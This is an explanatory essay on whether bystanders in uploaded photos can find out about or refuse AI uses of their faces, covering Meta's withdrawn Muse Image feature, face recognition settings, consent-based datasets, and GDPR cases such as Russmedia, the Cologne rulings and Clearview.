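### Taking the uploader's word

Under OpenAI's terms of use, users confirm that they have the rights and permissions needed for whatever they submit. If the guest needs her friends' agreement to give ChatGPT the party photo, she has promised that she has it, probably without noticing. The company can cite this promise if Anna complains, but the promise doesn't help Anna unless the guest asks her. Most uploaders in Such's survey had not asked, even about photos that later caused an argument.

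The company has no practical way to check the promise. It could make the promise more meaningful by asking the uploader a specific question each time, such as whether the people in the picture know that a model will edit it. Even then, the guest would have to answer on behalf of the caterer, whose name she doesn't know.

### Muse Image: three days of opting out

Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) announced an image generator on July 7, 2026. Users could name a public Instagram account in a request, and the model would use that account's photos to put its owner in a new picture. Meta suggested using this feature for event invitations and personalized graphics. It later removed that passage from the post, but MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026) had quoted it.

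Meta's image generation feature included every adult's public account by default and left out private accounts and those of users under 18. Meta did not notify people when someone used the feature to make a picture of them. Account holders could opt out by turning off two switches in Instagram's sharing settings, one for posts and one for reels. But Meta was still rolling out the switches when the feature launched, so some people may not have been able to opt out at first. Opting out also did not delete pictures that other users had already made. According to Proton (2026), reporters who tried the feature made images of people they had never followed or had any contact with. Proton has a conflict of interest because it sells a rival image generator, but its description of the settings agrees with those from other sources.

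Critics objected mainly to the opt-out default. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, told its members and all other Instagram users to opt out and called anything short of a clear opt-in unacceptable, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey's *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. The talent agency CAA wanted "clear, documented consent" before any third party used a person's likeness, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). It also wanted people to be able to set their own terms and monitor how others used their image. In *Meta AI Image Generation Feature Is an Egregious Invasion of User Privacy*, Public Citizen called on Congress to require consent by law.

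Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a point closer to Nissenbaum's. He said people who posted public photos years ago could not have expected an AI image generator to use them, according to *Meta’s Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent* (Ticong, 2026). By that reasoning, a person who chose a public account in 2016 accepted that strangers would look at her pictures, and Meta treated this as permission for strangers to make new ones with AI.

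Meta first defended the feature. A spokesperson told reporters that it had strong safeguards from the start and that adults could opt out "with just a couple clicks," according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s latest feature uses Instagram content for AI fodder* (2026). Meta also said it had built the tool to block violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. That would protect people only from some kinds of picture, and many critics objected to strangers making any picture of them without asking.

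On July 10, about 77 hours after the launch, Meta withdrew the feature. It said it had meant to offer a useful creative tool and give people control over whether others could use their public content, but had heard that the feature "missed the mark." It did not say whether the mistake was the default, the missing notices or something else. SAG-AFTRA called the decision responsible.

Meta withdrew only the option to use other people's accounts. Muse Image is still available, and Meta advertises it for editing existing photos and combining several of them. The guest can therefore still upload the party photo and ask for a picture of Anna somewhere she has never been. This is somewhat harder than typing an account name, because the user must already have a photo, but Anna has no more say than before. Meta also suggests using the model to erase a "photobomber" from the background, so it can remove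 the caterer from the photo, but only if the guest chooses to do so.

In *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), the law firm CMS described the concern as being about training an image generator on public posts. The withdrawn feature instead used an account's photos as references for a particular picture. Ending the feature did not change what Meta trains its models on, which is the subject of a separate lawsuit.

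### Did the other people in an account's photos have any control?

Only the account holder could use the off switch. If the guest posted the party photo on her public Instagram account, she could keep it out of Muse Image, but Anna could not. Anna's own switches applied only to what she had posted herself, and the caterer had none.

Meta's exclusion of children also applied to accounts, not faces. Anna's eight-year-old daughter is in the front of a photo on an adult's page, but she has no account to exclude. Ticong reports that Meta did not explain how the tool handled a child shown in an adult's public post.

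It is less clear how easily someone could have used the feature to make an image of a bystander. Proton states that the feature could draw on other people in an account's photos, including children. Fstoppers' *Meta Just Made Your Public Instagram Photos Fair Game for AI* adds portrait clients, who may fill the frame in photos on a photographer's page that they don't control. Neither source reports a test on a group photo. The model was built to depict the account holder, and with nine faces in a photo it might have needed a description such as "the woman in the doorway." Meta may also have had a filter that it didn't describe. But it announced no control that people in the photos could use before somebody made an image of them, so they probably had none.

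Afterwards, she might have tried reporting the image. Meta's *Report a photo or video that violates your privacy*, which covers Meta AI and its video service Vibes, tells people to report only images of their own child under 13 or of someone they legally represent. Meta writes that in most other cases it will not be able to remove a photo for privacy reasons. It says parents of older children should help them send their own request, which implies that a pictured person can ask, but the page doesn't explain how an adult would do so. The page appears to date from shortly before Muse Image. Meta's separate rules against abusive images would still have applied.

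### Face recognition settings at Facebook and Google

For about four years from December 2017, Facebook used face recognition to tell people when somebody posted a photo they were in, even if nobody had tagged them. Muse Image gave bystanders no such notice. Facebook users who were notified could tag themselves, ask the uploader to take the photo down, or report it. The notices went only to users who had face recognition turned on and were allowed to see the photo. Anna might have learned about the party photo this way, but not if the guest had posted it to a group that left her out.

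In 2019, Facebook replaced its older tag suggestion setting with a single face recognition setting. Face recognition would be off for anyone who didn't already have the new setting and ignored the notice about it. By the time Facebook shut the system down in 2021, more than a third of its daily users had opted in. Facebook attributed the shutdown to public concern about the technology and a lack of clear rules from regulators. Users lost the notices that they might be in other people's photos, as well as a feature that read out friends' names when describing photos to blind people.

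Neither the setting nor the notices helped non-users such as Clayton Zellmer. Facebook deleted his face signatures at once, but he had no way to stop it from measuring his face. Facebook would have had to store a template of his face to notify him.

Google Photos gives this choice only to the library's owner. The guest can turn off face grouping, and Google then deletes the groups, the face templates used to make them and the names she added. She can also hide one person's group. Anna has no setting that keeps her out of the guest's groups, and Google doesn't tell her that she is in one.

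Google doesn't offer face grouping in every country. Meta has also limited features by location. In 2022 it turned off some avatars and photo filters for users in Texas and Illinois, which have laws on biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *Meta temporarily cuts photo filters to sidestep biometric data privacy lawsuits*. Meta denied that the filters used face recognition or identified anyone.

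Withholding a feature in a region protects people who have never heard of it, without requiring the company to identify them. But availability depends on where the uploader lives. If the caterer lives in Chicago and works at a party in Indiana, a guest who lives in Indiana can use the feature on the caterer's face. People in regions where companies withhold features also lose features that many of them would like.

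### Asking the person pictured

OpenAI's Sora app, which made short videos from written requests, came closest to what SAG-AFTRA and CAA were asking for. When it launched in September 2025, a user who wanted to appear in videos recorded a short clip of her face and voice, which the app used to check her identity and that she was a real person. She then chose who could put her in a video. She could see every video that included her, even other people's unpublished drafts, and could delete them or withdraw her permission at any time. If a user never opted in, nobody could use her likeness through this feature.

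At first, Sora also rejected uploaded pictures of realistic people, which mattered more for bystanders. The guest could not have animated the party photo, no matter how many of her friends liked the idea. Like I-Pic, Sora treated an unknown face as a refusal, so the caterer would not have had to register.

The consent feature did not stop users from making videos of celebrities who had not agreed to appear, because a model trained on many pictures of a famous person can produce their likeness from a name or a description. Ticong reports that OpenAI promised more detailed controls and shut Sora down some months later. Companies close products for many reasons, so the closure doesn't show that the consent feature failed, but nobody can now study how it would have worked over several years.

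Meta had also used this design. Under the terms in Meta's *AI Disclosures*, a user who wants Meta AI to make images of her supplies photos of herself, and she can disable the feature by deleting them. This older feature asked people before generating pictures of them at their own request, while Muse Image generated pictures of them at a stranger's request without asking. Biometric law may partly explain the difference, because Meta's terms discuss the Illinois and Texas statutes at length, but consent is more obviously needed when a stranger makes the request.

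A service can easily ask for consent when the person pictured is also the user. Asking the other people in an uploaded photo is much harder, so Sora refused such photos. An assistant that people use to sort, search and describe their albums can't refuse those photos without giving up the feature.

### Objecting to AI training

According to the British consumer organisation Which?, Meta can use public photos, captions and posts from users over 18 to train its generative AI models. The Which? guide explains how to opt out. In Europe, Meta offers users an objection form, and a court in Cologne allowed the training to go ahead in 2025. Rights elsewhere are weaker, and Consumer NZ, a New Zealand consumer group, has argued that the country needs a law like the GDPR so that people there can refuse too.

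Meta acknowledges on its privacy pages that it may process information about people who don't use its products, for example if they appear in a picture that a user has shared. It adds that objecting doesn't stop this for users either, because they may still appear in other people's public posts. If Anna objects, Meta should leave out the photos she posted, but it can still train on the party photo if the guest made it public.

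The guest's own objection would do more for Anna, since it would keep out the photo and everyone in it. Suppose the caterer appears in public photos from five different guests, and one user in ten objects. The chance that all five have objected is

0.1^5 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. The real share of users who object may be higher or lower, but the caterer would need a very high one before other people's objections protected her.

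In 2023, Meta introduced a separate form for non-users to make requests about what it calls third-party information. The form asked for a name, an email address, a country, and examples of prompts that had made Meta's AI produce the person's information, with a screenshot. Meta said it would review requests according to local law and would not grant them automatically.

Requiring that evidence makes some sense for text, since a man who asks a chatbot about himself and gets his home address can take a screenshot. The caterer would have to get a model to produce her face. Models very rarely reproduce a training photo, so she would almost certainly fail even if Meta had trained on 30 photos of her. A form that accepted a picture of her face would be easier to use but would mean more face recognition.

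Because unlearning is so unreliable, an objection also applies mainly to later training.

### Datasets made with consent

Some companies have avoided the problem by paying people to be in the pictures. Sony AI, Sony's research arm, published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in November 2025. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants gave informed consent, received payment and can withdraw. If someone withdraws, Sony can delete their images from its own copy, but it relies on researchers who have downloaded the dataset to delete them from theirs.

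For FHIBE, Sony's team also used an image generator to paint over people in the background who hadn't agreed to be included, as well as details such as licence plates. This removed bystanders without anyone having to find out who they were. The method was practical partly because people checked the results, and ten thousand pictures are few enough for that.

Meta's Casual Conversations datasets mostly avoid bystanders by filming one person at a time. The first, from 2021, has about 45,000 videos of 3,011 paid participants, who stated their own age and gender so that nobody had to guess them from their faces. The second, from 2023, has about 26,000 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries.

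Both companies built these datasets to test whether models work equally well for different groups of people, which takes far fewer pictures than training a general model. FHIBE has about five images per person. At that rate, a company would need about 190 million participants to collect a billion pictures, and paying each of them ten dollars would cost $1.9 billion, not including the cost of checking the images. Collecting more pictures of each person would reduce the cost, but the pictures would be less varied. The cost is a good reason why no company trains a general model only on pictures like these, but it doesn't justify leaving bystanders visible in the pictures a company already has.

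### Whether the caterer could refuse

| Design | Could she find out? | Could she refuse? | Would the company act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader's promise (OpenAI's terms) | Only if the guest tells her | Only by persuading the guest | The company doesn't check |
| Opt-out for account holders (Muse Image) | No | Only by persuading each account holder | Yes for new pictures, but existing ones stayed |
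| Facebook's face recognition setting, until 2021 | No, notices went only to users | No | Facebook deleted her measurement anyway |
| Google's face grouping switch | No | Only by persuading the guest | Yes, if the guest turned it off |
| Feature withheld in a region | She doesn't need to | The company has refused for her | Yes, unless the uploader is somewhere else |
| Opt-in for the person pictured (Sora) | She doesn't need to | Doing nothing counts as refusing | Mostly, though users found ways around it |
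| Meta's form for non-users | Only from Meta's general statements | Yes, if she can produce evidence | At Meta's discretion |
| Paid dataset (FHIBE) | Yes if she took part, and otherwise the team removed her | Yes | Yes, in Sony's own copy |

No design that uses bystanders' faces passes all three parts of the test. The designs that do best leave out each bystander's face unless that person has agreed, so they protect even the caterer who never heard about the photo. Leaving faces out is easiest where bystanders add little to the product, as in training or generating new pictures of people. It is hardest in a private album, where the guest wants to see her friends and the case for stopping her is weakest.

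Opt-in would not help as much as the campaign against Muse Image implied. On August 4, 2026, nearly 40 organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and SAG-AFTRA, signed Public Citizen's *Meta Must Put Consent Before AI Data Collection* (2026), an open letter that urged Meta to get affirmative consent before it processes biometric data. The letter was partly about Meta's planned wearable cameras. The signatories noted that bystanders often have no meaningful chance to consent, but they did not explain how Meta should ask bystanders for consent. If Muse Image had required every account holder to opt in, far fewer people would have been exposed to it, but a party guest who opted in would still have exposed other people in her photos, such as the caterer.

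## Who is responsible under the GDPR for a photo of someone else?

Suppose the party was in Hamburg, and Anna wants the photo off every service that holds it. Other people can recognize her in it, so it is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR lets her ask what is happening to the picture, request its deletion and claim damages for unlawful use. She has to bring most of these claims against a controller, the person or company that decides why and how to process the data. A company that only follows someone else's instructions is a processor and has narrower duties, mostly about security. Before she can complain, Anna has to work out whether the controller is the guest, the service or both. If the service only stores the photo, there may be no controller who has to answer her.

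### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to people who process data in a purely personal or household activity. Without this exemption, the guest would need a legal ground for every snapshot and might have to give the caterer a privacy notice. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of EU law is final, has read the exemption narrowly since before the GDPR, when a 1995 directive worded it almost identically.

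In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer made web pages about her fellow parish workers. She wrote on one page that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. The Court held that the household exemption did not cover pages that anyone on the internet could read. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man put a camera on his house after somebody broke his windows. It also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The Court held that a camera covering even part of a public space was not purely personal, although it accepted that he might have a legitimate interest in protecting his home. Someone who loses the exemption has not necessarily broken the law, but must justify the recording.

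The guest is probably exempt from the GDPR if she photographs her friends in Anna's home and sends them the picture, but probably not if she posts it on a public page. Her exemption does not extend to the service. Under the GDPR's preamble, using a social network can count as an exempt household activity, but the law still applies to companies that provide the means for it.

This can leave Anna with no controller to write to. A company that only stores the photo and shows it to the guest on request is arguably the guest's processor. It has to keep the photo secure, but the guest, whose instructions it follows, is exempt. If the company uses the photo for a purpose of its own, it becomes a controller for that use.

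The Hamburg data protection authority argues that a user can also lose her household exemption because of how a company uses the data. PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026) describes the authority's report of September 10, 2026, on Meta's camera glasses. If the wearer has not opted out of AI training, the authority argues, recordings of other people leave the wearer's private life because they go to a company for an unrelated purpose. The wearer and Meta then become joint controllers, and each needs a legal basis for using the bystanders' data. The authority found that neither consent nor legitimate interests would normally provide one.

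That argument would also apply to cameras that aren't in glasses. If it is right, a guest who attaches the party photo to a chatbot that trains on conversations by default could share responsibility for the training. It seems harsh to hold her liable for a setting she may never have seen, and no court has gone that far with an ordinary photo upload. If the guest does share responsibility, Anna could take her complaint to either her or the chatbot company, because the GDPR lets people claim against any joint controller.

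Reuter (2026) reports in *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* that the Hamburg authority found the glasses' recording light hard to notice and considers the glasses lawful only in exceptional cases. The Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, considers the light visible and so sees no basis for a ban, according to Nicolaus (2026) in *Debatte um Smart Glasses*. Bergt (2026) reports in *Smart Glasses* that a consumer organisation sued Ray-Ban over the glasses in November. A guest holding up a phone is easier to notice, so for ordinary photos the dispute over the light matters less than the point about training.

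Berchtold and Schwind, lawyers at the firm Reed Smith, describe a case decided by the higher regional court in Dresden. Somebody had uploaded a photo of a badly parked car to an app for reporting parking violations, and a passenger was visible in it. The court held that the upload was unlawful because nobody needed the passenger's image to report the car. It awarded the passenger €100 for non-material harm and legal fees, and said the passenger could demand deletion.

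The court did not require the photo to be published for the GDPR to apply, so the case is closer to the party photo than most rulings about websites are. The uploader could have cropped out the passenger and still reported the car. The caterer could similarly argue that a company training on the party photo doesn't need the caterer in it. That argument is harder to make about the guest's album, which is meant to keep a picture of the evening as it was.

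### The false advertisement on Russmedia's website

The leading case on a company's responsibility for pictures that a user uploads comes from Romania. On August 1, 2018, an unidentified person placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, an online marketplace owned by Russmedia Digital. It falsely stated that a woman was offering sexual services and included her phone number and photographs of her. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A court in Cluj-Napoca awarded her €7,000. On appeal, another court sided with Russmedia because it merely hosted other people's content, and the woman appealed again. The third court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret EU law, according to *Data protection* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on its judgment of December 2, 2025.

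The Court first had to decide what kind of data the advertisement contained. The GDPR gives extra protection to special category data, which includes information about health, religion, political opinions and sex life. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, explains that the advertisement fell into this category because it made a claim about the woman's sex life, even though the claim was false. The text beside the photographs made the advertisement sensitive, as there is no suggestion that the photographs themselves were intimate.

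Russmedia argued that it could not be a controller because it had not decided what the advertisement said. The Court replied that anyone who influences the processing of data for their own purposes, and so helps to determine its purposes and means, may be a controller. It relied on several facts about the marketplace:

- Russmedia's terms let it copy, modify, distribute and pass on what users published, including for its own commercial purposes.
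- It set the conditions under which advertisements reached the public.
- It let people advertise anonymously, which made it easier to publish somebody's data without their consent.

Russmedia was therefore a joint controller with the person who placed the advertisement. The Court's Advocate General, who advises it before it rules, had taken a different view.

As a controller, an online marketplace must screen advertisements for sensitive data before publishing them. If it finds any, it must check whether the advertiser is the person the data is about. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that this person has given explicit consent or that another GDPR exception applies. It must also take appropriate technical measures against other sites copying such advertisements. Marketplaces cannot avoid these duties by invoking the protections that EU law gives to hosting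 services, according to the text of the ruling reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency. The Court left it to the Romanian judges to decide what the woman should receive.

The ruling comes unusually close to requiring a company to ask a bystander. Russmedia would have had to find out whether the woman agreed, even though she had no part in the upload. But the duty applies to publishing sensitive data, and the Court did not say which technical measures would be enough.

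### Does the reasoning reach social networks?

The Berlin and Hamburg authorities welcomed the judgment on the day it came out. In May 2026 the Hamburg authority, which supervises Facebook, Instagram and YouTube in Germany, published a longer analysis, *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (HmbBfDI, 2026). The authority concludes that a social network can be a controller if it spreads personal content in its own interest, for instance by ranking posts to suit its business. The networks also give themselves broad rights over what users post, as Russmedia did.

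The authority does not want networks to check everything in advance, though. It accepts such checks for business accounts, but thinks they would usually be disproportionate for private accounts, because people use these to express opinions. Filters would delay lawful posts and block some of them. For example, a network might receive 10 million photos a day, of which one in a thousand reveals something sensitive about a person who has not agreed. A filter that catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would block 9,500 photos correctly and 99,900 by mistake, so more than nine in ten blocked photos would be harmless.

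For private accounts, the authority instead focuses mainly on what happens after a complaint. If Anna reports an unlawful post, the network must remove it and, where the violation is serious, try to stop recognizably identical content from reappearing. The authority calls this "notice and sweep". A network can look for copies of the same picture by comparing whole images, without measuring any faces, but this would not find different pictures of Anna from the same party. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has a pending case between the politician Renate Künast and Meta on how far such duties go. According to Loschelder (2026), Meta had deleted a meme that falsely quoted her but refused to keep similar ones off the site. The judges had paused the case to wait for *Russmedia*.

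Critics think the Court has damaged the rules that protect hosting services. Under the EU's e-Commerce Directive, and now the Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for illegal content it does not know about, and governments may not require it to monitor everything its users post. Heidrich, in *The Russmedia ruling of the ECJ*, gives the example of a forum post about depression. The operator would have to identify the poster to check that they were writing about themselves, so a data protection rule would force it to collect more personal data.

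For photos, the obvious check is to compare the face with an identity document or a new selfie, so the network would be running face recognition on its own users.

Cisse and O'Connell (2026), lawyers at Linklaters, note that the legislation is circular, because the e-Commerce Directive excludes data protection questions from its scope while the GDPR leaves the directive's liability rules unaffected. The Court resolved this in favour of the GDPR, partly because data protection is a fundamental right. Cisse and O'Connell ask whether a social network would now have to confirm that both people in an engagement post had agreed to it, since a post about a couple can reveal their sexual orientation. They also warn that platforms could face liability of unpredictable size to an unpredictable number of people.

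On the ban on general monitoring, the Court said only that duties under the GDPR do not count as such monitoring. Woods notes that it did not explain why, although a marketplace can hardly find the sensitive advertisements without scanning all of them. She also thinks the ruling builds on earlier cases and that the Court seems to treat its reasons for calling Russmedia a controller as alternatives, any one of which might be enough. An analysis published on LexBlog takes the opposite view, that the judgment depends on its particular facts. Reed Smith suggests that a platform with narrower terms of use might not be a joint controller at all.

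The critics' case is strongest on checks before publication, where Hamburg partly agrees with them. Their case is weaker against holding a company responsible once it exploits a photo for its own purposes, because a company that claims the right to reuse a picture has less reason to object to being held responsible for the people in it.

### What carries over to a private upload

The guest who gives her photo to an AI assistant has not published it. The Hamburg authority says the *Russmedia* duties apply only to platforms where users can publish content, meaning make it available to an unlimited number of people on the internet. Some of the reasoning in *Russmedia* still applies to the guest's case.

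| What the Court required of Russmedia | Does it carry over to a private upload to an AI service? |
|---|---|
| Answering for the data as a controller | Yes, if the service uses the photo for its own purposes, such as advertising or training. Doubtful for plain storage |
| Looking for sensitive data before publication | No, since the service publishes nothing. But if it makes use of sensitive data itself, it still needs one of the GDPR's exceptions |
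| Checking that the uploader is the person shown, or has that person's explicit consent | Not as a check on every upload. The guest's acceptance of the terms still does not count as Anna's consent |
| Hindering copies on other websites | Only as part of the general duty to keep data secure |
| Doing without the hosting defence | Probably, for claims under the GDPR |

If the assistant later used the photo to put Anna into a picture for a public page, the company running the page would be in a position much like Russmedia's.

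A German court has already applied similar reasoning to private conversations with a chatbot. On September 17, 2026, the regional court in Cologne ruled against the company that supplies Snapchat in Germany, in a case brought by a federation of consumer organisations. Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, is based on ChatGPT and open to users from the age of 13. Landgericht Köln's *33 O 120/24* (2026) records that a notice told people before their first use that the information they gave could help to personalize the service, including its advertisements. The company argued that only its American parent collected the data. The judges held the German supplier at least jointly responsible because its own terms gave it such broad rights to use the data, according to de lege data's *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (2026), a lawyer's blog.

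Snap also argued that it had not wanted any sensitive information. It had advised users not to share any, though on a page most of them would never read, and it claimed that any they typed anyway was forced upon it. The court rejected this argument because the ban on processing sensitive data in Article 9 of the GDPR applies whether or not the company meant to collect it, and because the chatbot had invited people to ask it all sorts of questions. Tapping "ok" on the notice did not count as consent. The judgment was not yet final when Hesse (2026) reported it in *Landgericht Köln* in mid-October.

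The case was about what users typed into the chat, but a photo can reveal sensitive information just as easily. Suppose the guest uploads the party photo and asks why Anna has a glass of water, and the assistant suggests that she is recovering from alcoholism. The conversation now contains a statement about her health, which by the reasoning in *Russmedia* would be sensitive even if it were wrong. The Cologne ruling suggests that a company using such a conversation to choose advertisements could not defend itself by saying that it had not asked about Anna's health. Anna also has not consented to any use of her data.

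The Cologne order covers only advertising, so it does little to show that the assistant may not answer the guest at all. It is also unclear how much a picture has to reveal before it becomes sensitive in itself. The Court of Justice reads the category of sensitive data broadly, and a wheelchair or a headscarf in the background reveals something about health or religion. If every such picture fell under Article 9, ordinary photo storage would be hard to run lawfully, so courts are likely to consider what the service does with the picture.

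### When a face in a photo becomes biometric data

Biometric data is also special category data when a company uses it to identify people. Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines it as personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. The definition lists facial images as an example, but under Recital 51, part of the GDPR's preamble, photographs count only when somebody processes them by a specific technical means that allows the unique identification or authentication of a person.

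Article 9 then bans processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone, unless an exception applies. This means checking both what the data makes possible and what the company wants it for.

Storing the party photo does not bring the faces in it under Article 9. Drawing a box around each face normally doesn't either, because the software only detects that a face is there. The Hamburg authority used this distinction between detecting and identifying in its report on Meta's glasses, which put masking circles over faces in some images. According to PPC Land, the companion app also had database tables with names such as "face" and "face_group", but they were empty, so the authority could not confirm that the glasses were identifying anyone. Outside researchers had reported in June that they could trigger face recognition, before Meta changed the software.

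A face template, by contrast, can distinguish Anna from everyone else in the library. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed a similar case in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. It concluded that a shop that stores templates to notice when a customer comes back is uniquely identifying that customer, even if it never learns a name. By this reasoning, face grouping falls under Article 9 even before the guest types "Anna", because its purpose is to find the same person again.

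The guidelines also help the caterer. They describe a hotel that uses face recognition to spot important guests, who have all agreed to it. The system must scan everyone else too to find them, so the Board considered it unlawful unless the other guests had also given explicit consent. A photo service that looks for Anna must likewise measure the caterer's face to rule her out. Article 9 would probably also have covered the face signatures that Facebook quickly deleted, although an American court held that they could not identify anyone.

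Who has to comply depends on where the grouping happens. If the guest's phone groups the faces and keeps the templates, the household exemption probably covers her, and the company that wrote the software holds no data. If a company creates and stores the templates on its own servers, the GDPR applies to it. The company could still argue that it only follows the guest's instructions, but that is harder to argue if it chooses the method, sets the thresholds and decides how long to keep the templates. If it is a controller, it would normally need explicit consent from everyone whose face it measured, not just from the guest. The exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves doesn't cover a picture that somebody else posted.

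The threshold offers limited protection, because an assistant can identify the caterer from the lettering on her apron without measuring her face. Article 9 may then not apply, but the ordinary rules still do, since the Hamburg authority regards distinctive clothing or a visible name badge as enough to make someone identifiable.

### Clearview and the photos that other people posted

Clearview AI, an American company, offers the clearest example of face recognition built on posted photos. It copied billions of pictures from websites and social networks, computed a template for each face, and sold searches mainly to the police. A client uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back similar faces with links to the pages they came from. If one guest had posted the party photo publicly, an officer could find the caterer through it, even if her own accounts were private.

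Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. All four found that Clearview had no legal basis for building its database, and none accepted that it could use photos because they were publicly visible online. Clearview disputes that the GDPR applies to it. It has no office in the EU, so the fines and any orders to delete data are difficult to enforce. Europeans who want their faces removed from the database therefore have a strong legal case but are unlikely to get them removed.

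In Britain, the dispute has mostly been about jurisdiction. The Information Commissioner fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023 because it thought British data protection law did not cover work done for Clearview's clients, which were foreign law enforcement and security bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed. It held that a private company could not avoid the law by pointing to the activities of foreign governments, and sent the case back. Jurisdiction matters to bystanders because most companies that might search their faces are abroad.

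In the United States, people in Clearview's database brought a class action, mainly under Illinois's biometric law. Clearview had too little cash for a large payment, so the parties agreed on a settlement that would have given the class a 23 percent stake in the company's future value. Compensation for people who objected to the database would therefore have depended on its commercial success. In July 2026 a federal appeals court in Chicago threw out the settlement. According to *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* (Bilyk, 2026), the judges found that the lawyers had not represented everyone involved and that the deal served largely to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large payment later.

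## Can European services train AI on photos of people who never agreed?

Four European regulators found that Clearview had no legal basis for its database of faces. Meta has so far had more success training AI models on photos that Europeans post publicly. Instead of asking for consent, it relied on legitimate interests, a ground in the GDPR that lets a company use personal data if it has a good enough reason and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop the training, even though the judges accepted that people in other users' photos could not object for themselves.

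### The three-step test

The European Data Protection Board explained how this ground applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish regulator had asked for the opinion because the national regulators had no common position. A company has to pass three steps:

1. Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, as opposed to speculative. The Board gives developing a chatbot as an example.
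2. The training must be necessary for that interest. It isn't necessary if a less intrusive method, such as training without personal data, would work just as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest.

In the third step, regulators consider how revealing the data is, how many people it concerns and whether any of them are children. They also consider what people could reasonably expect. This depends on whether the data was public, whether the person has any relationship with the company, what privacy settings the source offered, and whether the person knows the data is online. Mentioning training in a privacy policy is not enough to make it a reasonable expectation. If the balance seems to go against the company, it can add safeguards, such as an unconditional opt-out before training starts, but measures that the law already requires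 don't count.

### The party photo under the test

Suppose the guest posts the party photo on her public Instagram account and Meta wants to train on it. Meta passes the first step easily because it wants to build an assistant, but the second is harder. A model can learn what a birthday party looks like from a picture with blurred faces, and the Board suggests masking personal data where the details don't matter for the training. Meta could reply that a model that draws or describes people must be trained on real faces. The company could get some of those from paid participants, but probably not enough.

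The result of the third step depends on the person. The guest has an account, chose to make the photo public and can object to the training. Anna may also have an account and know about the training, but she didn't decide to post this picture. Her daughter is eight, and the caterer has no relationship with Meta and doesn't know the photo exists. On the Board's factors, Meta has a good case for using the guest's data, a doubtful one for Anna's, and a weak one for the child's and the caterer's unless it hides their faces.

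The Board calls personal data first-party if the company collected it from the person it is about, and third-party if it came from somebody else. So the same photo is first-party data about the guest and third-party data about Anna. In the Cologne case, "first-party data" meant whatever adult users had made public on Meta's services, including their pictures of other people.

### What the Cologne court decided

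The German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW applied for an injunction on May 12, 2025, fifteen days before the training was due to start. The court heard the case on May 22 and ruled the next day, according to the judgment, which the organisation has put online. Because the proceedings were expedited, the judges needed to find Meta's account of the facts only somewhat more likely than not, and they could not refer questions to the Court of Justice. The ruling is final for those proceedings, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued a decision*, but judges in a full case could decide differently.

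The application covered public posts, photos, videos and comments on Facebook and Instagram from adults' accounts and from institutions such as schools and clubs, but not people's conversations with Meta's AI. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in an assistant that knew regional customs and could chat, help plan a holiday and create images. The consumer organisation argued that Meta could use anonymised or artificially generated data instead, but the judges saw no sufficiently reliable alternative, at least in the time they had.

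Meta took steps to de-identify names, email addresses, phone numbers, vehicle registration numbers and similar details, but heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the company did not conceal the faces in photos. The judges still had no doubt that the measures would reduce the overall risk. The measures do help when a post mentions the guest's phone number, but they do little for Anna, whom people recognize by her face.

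The judges partly agreed with the consumer organisation about what users could expect. They held that people could reasonably expect Meta to train on their posts only from June 26, 2024, when Meta had first planned to begin. Before that, many people had never heard of AI training. The Hamburg data protection authority, which gave its opinion at the hearing, preferred May 27, 2025. For older posts, the judges relied on users' ability to object or make the posts private.

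| Whose data | Could they expect the training? | Could they stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Users, in their own posts from June 26, 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Users, in their own older posts | No | Yes |
| Other people in a user's posts | The judges did not rely on this | Only if the account holder acted |

Meta won on all three rows, for different reasons. Users lost because they could have expected the training or could have stopped it. Neither reason applies to the caterer, as the judges acknowledged. They wrote that only the account holder's objection protects a third party, whether or not that third party uses Meta's services. They added that schools and kindergartens could not object on behalf of their accounts, and that adults and institutions might post photos of children.

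### Why people who could not object still lost

The judges considered the intrusion rather slight. The photos were already visible to everyone and searchable, so training on them was unlikely to cause new embarrassment or trouble at work. A model will also probably not reproduce information about a person that appears only once in a huge dataset. Meta told the court that it would exclude from future training any data that people wanted deleted, so the influence of that data would fade. The judges gave extra weight to Meta's interest because the EU wants to lead the world in trustworthy AI.

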